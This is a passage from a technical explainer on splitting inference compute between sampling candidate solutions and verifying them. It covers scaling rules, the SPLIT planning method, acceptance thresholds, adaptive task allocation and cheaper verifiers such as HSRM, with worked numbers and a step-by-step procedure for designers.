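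With equal computation, a majority vote did better than the verifier on small budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8 points. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it almost doubled the vote's accuracy but used 256 times as much computation. Some of the other gains are too small to mean much. For example, an improvement of 2.5 points on GPQA amounts to fewer than two of the test's 64 questions.

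For larger budgets, Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for the best split:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the budget, the number of solutions rises by a factor of 10^0.57, or 3.7, and the number of checks per solution by 10^0.39, or 2.5. The total number of checks, S × V, therefore rises about ninefold. When λ = 2, a system that draws 8 solutions and checks each 4 times uses 72 units of compute. With the larger budget, it would draw about 30 solutions and check each 10 times, using 630 units. The share of compute spent on generating solutions would fall from 11% to 5%. Nearly all of the additional compute goes into checking, although Singhi and colleagues describe the rule as scaling solutions faster than checks, which is true of checks per solution.

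The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for a Qwen model and 0.69 and 0.43 for a larger Llama. Each pair adds up to more than 1, which would make the total number of checks grow faster than the budget. That can't continue for long, so the rule is best read as a summary of results at the budgets tested.

### A larger policy or more candidates

The inference budget could also go toward running a larger policy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 when its search method suited the policy, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. But *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several test-time scaling methods on eight open-weight models and four sets of reasoning problems, and found that no method was best in every case.

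Whether to sample once from a larger model or many times from a smaller one depends heavily on the selector. Bae (2026) reports in *Give Up to Get More* that a single attempt by Llama-3-70B is right about 48% of the time on MATH and uses about as much compute as eight attempts by Llama-3-8B. Ten attempts by the smaller model have a coverage of 61%, so it is the better choice with a perfect verifier. Majority voting levels off near 43% for the smaller model, so under that selector one answer from the larger model is better than any number from the smaller one.

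In Iyengar's tests on competitive programming, always using the strongest model worked best when the price per token was the same for every model or grew with the square root of model size. It lost about 0.9 points when the price was proportional to model size.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

SPLIT, Iyengar's planning method, replaces fixed rules with measurements on a small set of tasks:

1. The developer draws a number of candidates per task, typically 32, and records which are correct and how the verifier judges them.
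2. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong candidates. It also estimates how far repeated checks of a candidate repeat the same mistake.
3. For every plan under consideration, SPLIT uses the accept-or-reject formula to predict average success, and it chooses the plan with the highest prediction.

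A plan specifies which models to use, in what proportions, and how many checks each candidate gets or how strict the threshold is. The budget then fixes the number of candidates. If each candidate and each check uses 1 unit, a budget of 64 units allows 32 candidates with one check each, 16 with three or 6 with nine.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each benchmark and tested the chosen plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the chosen plan fell short of the plan that did best on the test tasks. The smallest and largest figures for each rule come from different benchmarks or ways of counting cost.

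| Rule | Smallest shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, in a version suited to the setting | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Always one check per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted | 0.05 | 11.95 |
| Always the strongest model | 0.94 | 12.72 |
| Equal shares for every model | 2.33 | 16.74 |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 3.35 | 20.67 |

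Two other rules were tested only on software agents. Using a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell short by 2.62 points, and using no verifier fell short by 3.58 points. Every fixed rule therefore lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

The largest shortfalls exaggerate SPLIT's advantage. On MATH, one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model required about eight units, so with a budget of four the "strongest model" rule produced no answer. SPLIT drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and reached 36%. A developer following the rule would presumably have switched to the smaller model too. The comparison also applied Singhi and colleagues' exponents outside their original setting, in which one model divided its budget between solving and checking.

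SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the plans. If it predicts 60% for one plan and 55% for another, and the real figures are 50% and 45%, it still picks the better one. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan fell only 0.54 points short of the best.

The adapted exponents did slightly better than SPLIT on MATH-500 and in one test on competitive programming. Always using the strongest model beat SPLIT by about half a point when prices favoured large models. With real programming tests, SPLIT led that rule by 0.32 points, which could be chance. SPLIT's forecasts were better than those of a fitted power law when the verifier's errors capped accuracy, but slightly worse for coverage and clearly worse for selecting the highest-scoring agent run. The result also depends on using the right version of SPLIT.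 On software agents, the version that treated the verifier as equally reliable on every task fell 2.36 points short, while the version that let reliability vary fell 0.33 short. Letting the program choose between them gave a shortfall of 0.56 points, which is probably the fairest figure for a new user.

### How strict to be with an agent's runs

The software-agent test used 492 faults from SWE-bench Verified, with 22 recorded runs of one agent for each fault. A language model estimated the probability that each run's fix was correct, and SPLIT chose an acceptance threshold for a given number of runs. With one run, the verifier could reject the fix but had no other to choose, which explains the drop from 32.5% to 25.1% mentioned earlier. SPLIT therefore used no filter with one run, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

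The accept-or-reject formula shows why the best threshold changes. The table uses the earlier example with p = 0.3. The lenient filter accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, while the strict filter accepts 45% and 5%, respectively. If no candidate passes, the system submits nothing.

| Candidates | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
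| 2 | 30.0% | 42.9% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 65.8% | 75.4% |

The strict filter can reach higher precision, but it rejects more than half of the correct candidates, so it needs about ten draws to overtake the lenient filter. A developer who sets a threshold with sixteen draws and then cuts to two to save money should also lower the threshold.

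If the system must always submit something, choosing the highest-scoring run is simpler than using a threshold and, with two or more runs, more accurate. A threshold is still useful when submitting nothing is better than submitting a wrong fix.

### Stopping at the first accepted candidate

A system that stops at the first accepted candidate, as rejection sampling does, can spend the savings on tasks that are still unsolved.

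Suppose a single draw succeeds with probability 0.3 on each of 50 easy tasks and 0.02 on each of 50 hard ones, and the verifier makes no errors. Drawing ten candidates per task uses 1,000 draws and solves about 58 of the 100 tasks. If the system instead stops drawing for a task once it is solved, the same 1,000 draws allow up to 20 attempts per task and solve about 67 tasks. The extra attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks, because the system solves most of the easy ones within a few draws.

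Iyengar tested this on competitive programming by simulating draws from the measured rates. With a separate budget for each task, stopping early gave about the same success for 5–25% less computation. Pooling the saved computation and choosing the next model and task after each failure raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points, and from 15.3% to 16.0% with the largest budget. The gain was small because no model could solve most of the tasks with any number of attempts.

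Stopping early also takes longer than drawing all the candidates at once, because the system has to wait for each verdict before deciding whether to continue. Drawing in small batches is a reasonable compromise when users are waiting.

### Which tasks to abandon

Some unsolved tasks are worth more attempts than others. If a task has single-sample accuracy p and the system has already planned k attempts at it, one more attempt raises the chance of solving it by

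p(1 − p)^k

because the extra attempt matters only if it succeeds and all the others fail. A tenth attempt adds about 3.9 percentage points at p = 0.1, but only 0.1 points at either p = 0.5 or p = 0.001. The easier task is almost certainly solved by then, and the harder one is almost hopeless. The best plan therefore gives the most attempts to tasks of middling difficulty and abandons those that are out of reach.

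Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference computation among tasks and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. The best rule he tested draws enough candidates to reach a target coverage, up to a cap. Such a rule can use much of the budget on tasks the policy will probably never solve.

He compared the rules on stored samples with an average of 16 attempts per task. On problem sets that the models mostly failed, the best possible plan raised coverage by about 5 to 8 points over equal shares. The target-coverage rule achieved at most 13% of that gain, even though he gave it the true success rate for every task. On most of the easier sets, it achieved half or more of the possible gain because hardly any tasks there were hopeless.

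With a verifier, the system can decide after each failure which task to try next. If it has no information to tell the tasks apart, it can do no better than round-robin, which makes one attempt at each unsolved task in turn. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to make an initial estimate of each task's success rate, then lowered the estimate after each failure on that task. His method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each task from the current estimate and attempts the task with the highest draw.

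One method that used past results raised the share of MATH problems Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts. Two other methods gained about as much from past results, and none of the three helped without them.

Such records exist for a benchmark or regression tests that a developer runs on every new version of a model, but not for a new question from a user. Difficulty ratings that strong language models gave from the problems' text were poor substitutes. Their rank correlation with the Pythia models' success rates was only 0.36 to 0.40, and using them gained at most 1.7 points. Thompson sampling needed a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 just to match round-robin.

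The gain may also be smaller for better models. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, past results added about two points at four attempts per problem and almost nothing at sixteen. On a stronger Qwen model that already solved most problems, relying fully on past results lost up to 4.2 points, because the method neglected some hard problems it could have solved. Giving past results less weight reduced or removed this loss.

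### How verifier errors change the gain

False rejections hardly affected Thompson sampling's advantage over round-robin, but false acceptances nearly removed it. For Pythia-1.4B, the advantage was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 6.7 when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 when it accepted 5%. At the 5% rate, sixteen attempts at a task the model cannot solve have a 56% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. Round-robin then submits that answer and stops spending computation on the task, so Thompson sampling has little left to gain by avoiding such tasks.

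Bae concludes that the false acceptance rate must be well below the share of attempts that succeed. Unit tests and proof checkers can meet this condition, but most of the reward models he examined did not meet it on hard problems. On hard science questions, nine of them did about as well as chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On MATH-500, one process reward model achieved about half the gain that a perfect verifier would give.

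### Cheaper ways of checking

In the example with 30 solutions and 10 checks of each, halving the compute per check would almost halve the total compute. Making fewer checks also saves compute. *GICA*, by Amiri, V and colleagues, does this for process reward models that write out a long argument about every step of every solution. It uses a bandit algorithm, which chooses what to examine next based on the results so far. The algorithm shares information between related steps and concentrates on finding the best few candidates. On three sets of mathematics problems, GICA matched the accuracy of checking every step. It needed 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) similarly divides a fixed checking budget among candidates and the attributes to check, but its goal is to certify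 as many candidates as possible.

Another way is to check claims that several candidates share. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about medical images. Some candidate answers may depend on the image being an MRI scan and others on it being a CT scan, so checking the scan type can support one group and count against the other. The system chooses checks by how much they are likely to change the final selection relative to the inference budget they use.

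In an ideal case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking complete candidates. Suppose 64 candidates each represent a different one of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no claims. Checking the six claims identifies the correct candidate, while checking complete candidates one at a time would take at least 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

The practical gains were much smaller. With sixteen candidates per question on four medical benchmarks, Best-of-Evidence beat a majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 points, and only two of the four gains were clearly distinguishable from chance. It also used the test questions to estimate how reliable each kind of check was, which may inflate the results. The main problem was that the model's checks of individual claims were barely more accurate than guesses. Sharing a check among candidates reduces the number of checks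 needed, but an error in that check then affects all of those candidates. The gains were also limited because many questions had no correct candidate to select. On one benchmark, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and only 627 of those had a correct candidate.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reduces the compute needed for each check by using the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing. A text-based verifier has to process the whole solution again, whereas HSRM's verifier takes as input only the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. The verifier is a network with about 2 million parameters, trained on the policy's own solutions to score correct ones above wrong ones. DIVER's verifier for robot movements uses the policy's internal activity in a similar way.

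Li and Zhu tested best-of-8 with four Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematics problems. HSRM matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. On GSM8K, it nearly matched a process reward model with 7 billion parameters while using about 100,000 times less computation per check. The larger verifier stayed ahead on harder problems, especially AIME. HSRM's advantage over text-based verifiers seems to come from the hidden states. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, HSRM selected a correct answer on 86.3% of problems, compared with 82.2% for a text-based verifier of similar size.

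HSRM uses so little compute that a developer can score every candidate and spend nearly the whole budget on generation. But Li and Zhu's main comparison leaves out a majority vote over the same eight answers, which would also take almost no compute. HSRM needs access to the policy's hidden states, which a developer using a commercial model normally doesn't have. It also needs retraining for each new policy, because different models represent their reasoning differently. Li and Zhu tested it only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether hidden states would reveal as much about a long agent run, where success may depend on what happened in files and programs outside the model.

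### A procedure for designers

A designer can choose a split without using SPLIT itself, by measuring the same quantities and comparing a few plans:

1. **Collect a pilot.** Take at least a hundred tasks like those the system will face, draw 16 to 32 candidates for each, and label every candidate by a method more reliable than the verifier. Record what each candidate and check costs in money and time.
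2. **Measure the policy.** Calculate single-sample accuracy, coverage at each affordable N, and the accuracy of a majority vote if answers can match. Calculate coverage task by task, not from the average p.
3. **Measure the verifier.** Find the shares of correct and wrong candidates it accepts, separately for easy and hard tasks. If it gives scores, also measure how often the highest-scoring candidate is correct at each N.
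4. **Find the limiting factor.** Divide the accuracy of the selected answers by coverage. This gives the chance of choosing a correct candidate when one exists.
5. **Compare plans of equal cost.** Include one candidate from a larger policy, a vote, and several combinations of candidates and checks. Choose on half the pilot tasks and test on the other half.

Suppose at least one of eight candidates is correct on 80% of tasks, and the verifier picks a correct one on 60% of tasks. The verifier then succeeds on 60/80, or 75%, of the tasks where a correct candidate exists. If sampling sixteen candidates raised the 80% to 84% and the verifier still succeeded on 75% of those tasks, accuracy would rise to 63%. Keeping eight candidates but using a verifier that succeeds 85% of the time would raise accuracy to 68%, so the better verifier improves accuracy more if both changes require similar compute.

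If coverage were only 45% and the verifier already picked a correct candidate on 95% of the tasks that had one, even a perfect check would add only about two points. The designer should then try a stronger policy, or a second one that solves different tasks. More samples from the same policy are worth drawing only if coverage is still rising. If the verifier does no better than the vote, the designer can drop it and save the compute it uses.

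A pilot of a hundred tasks is too small to reliably detect small differences between plans. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about five percentage points, so comparing plans that differ by two or three points requires more tasks, or at least running both plans on the same ones. If the pilot shows no clear difference between two plans, the sensible choice is the one that uses less compute.

The designer should repeat the measurements whenever the policy changes. In Iyengar's data on short programming exercises, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong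 answers from the larger model.
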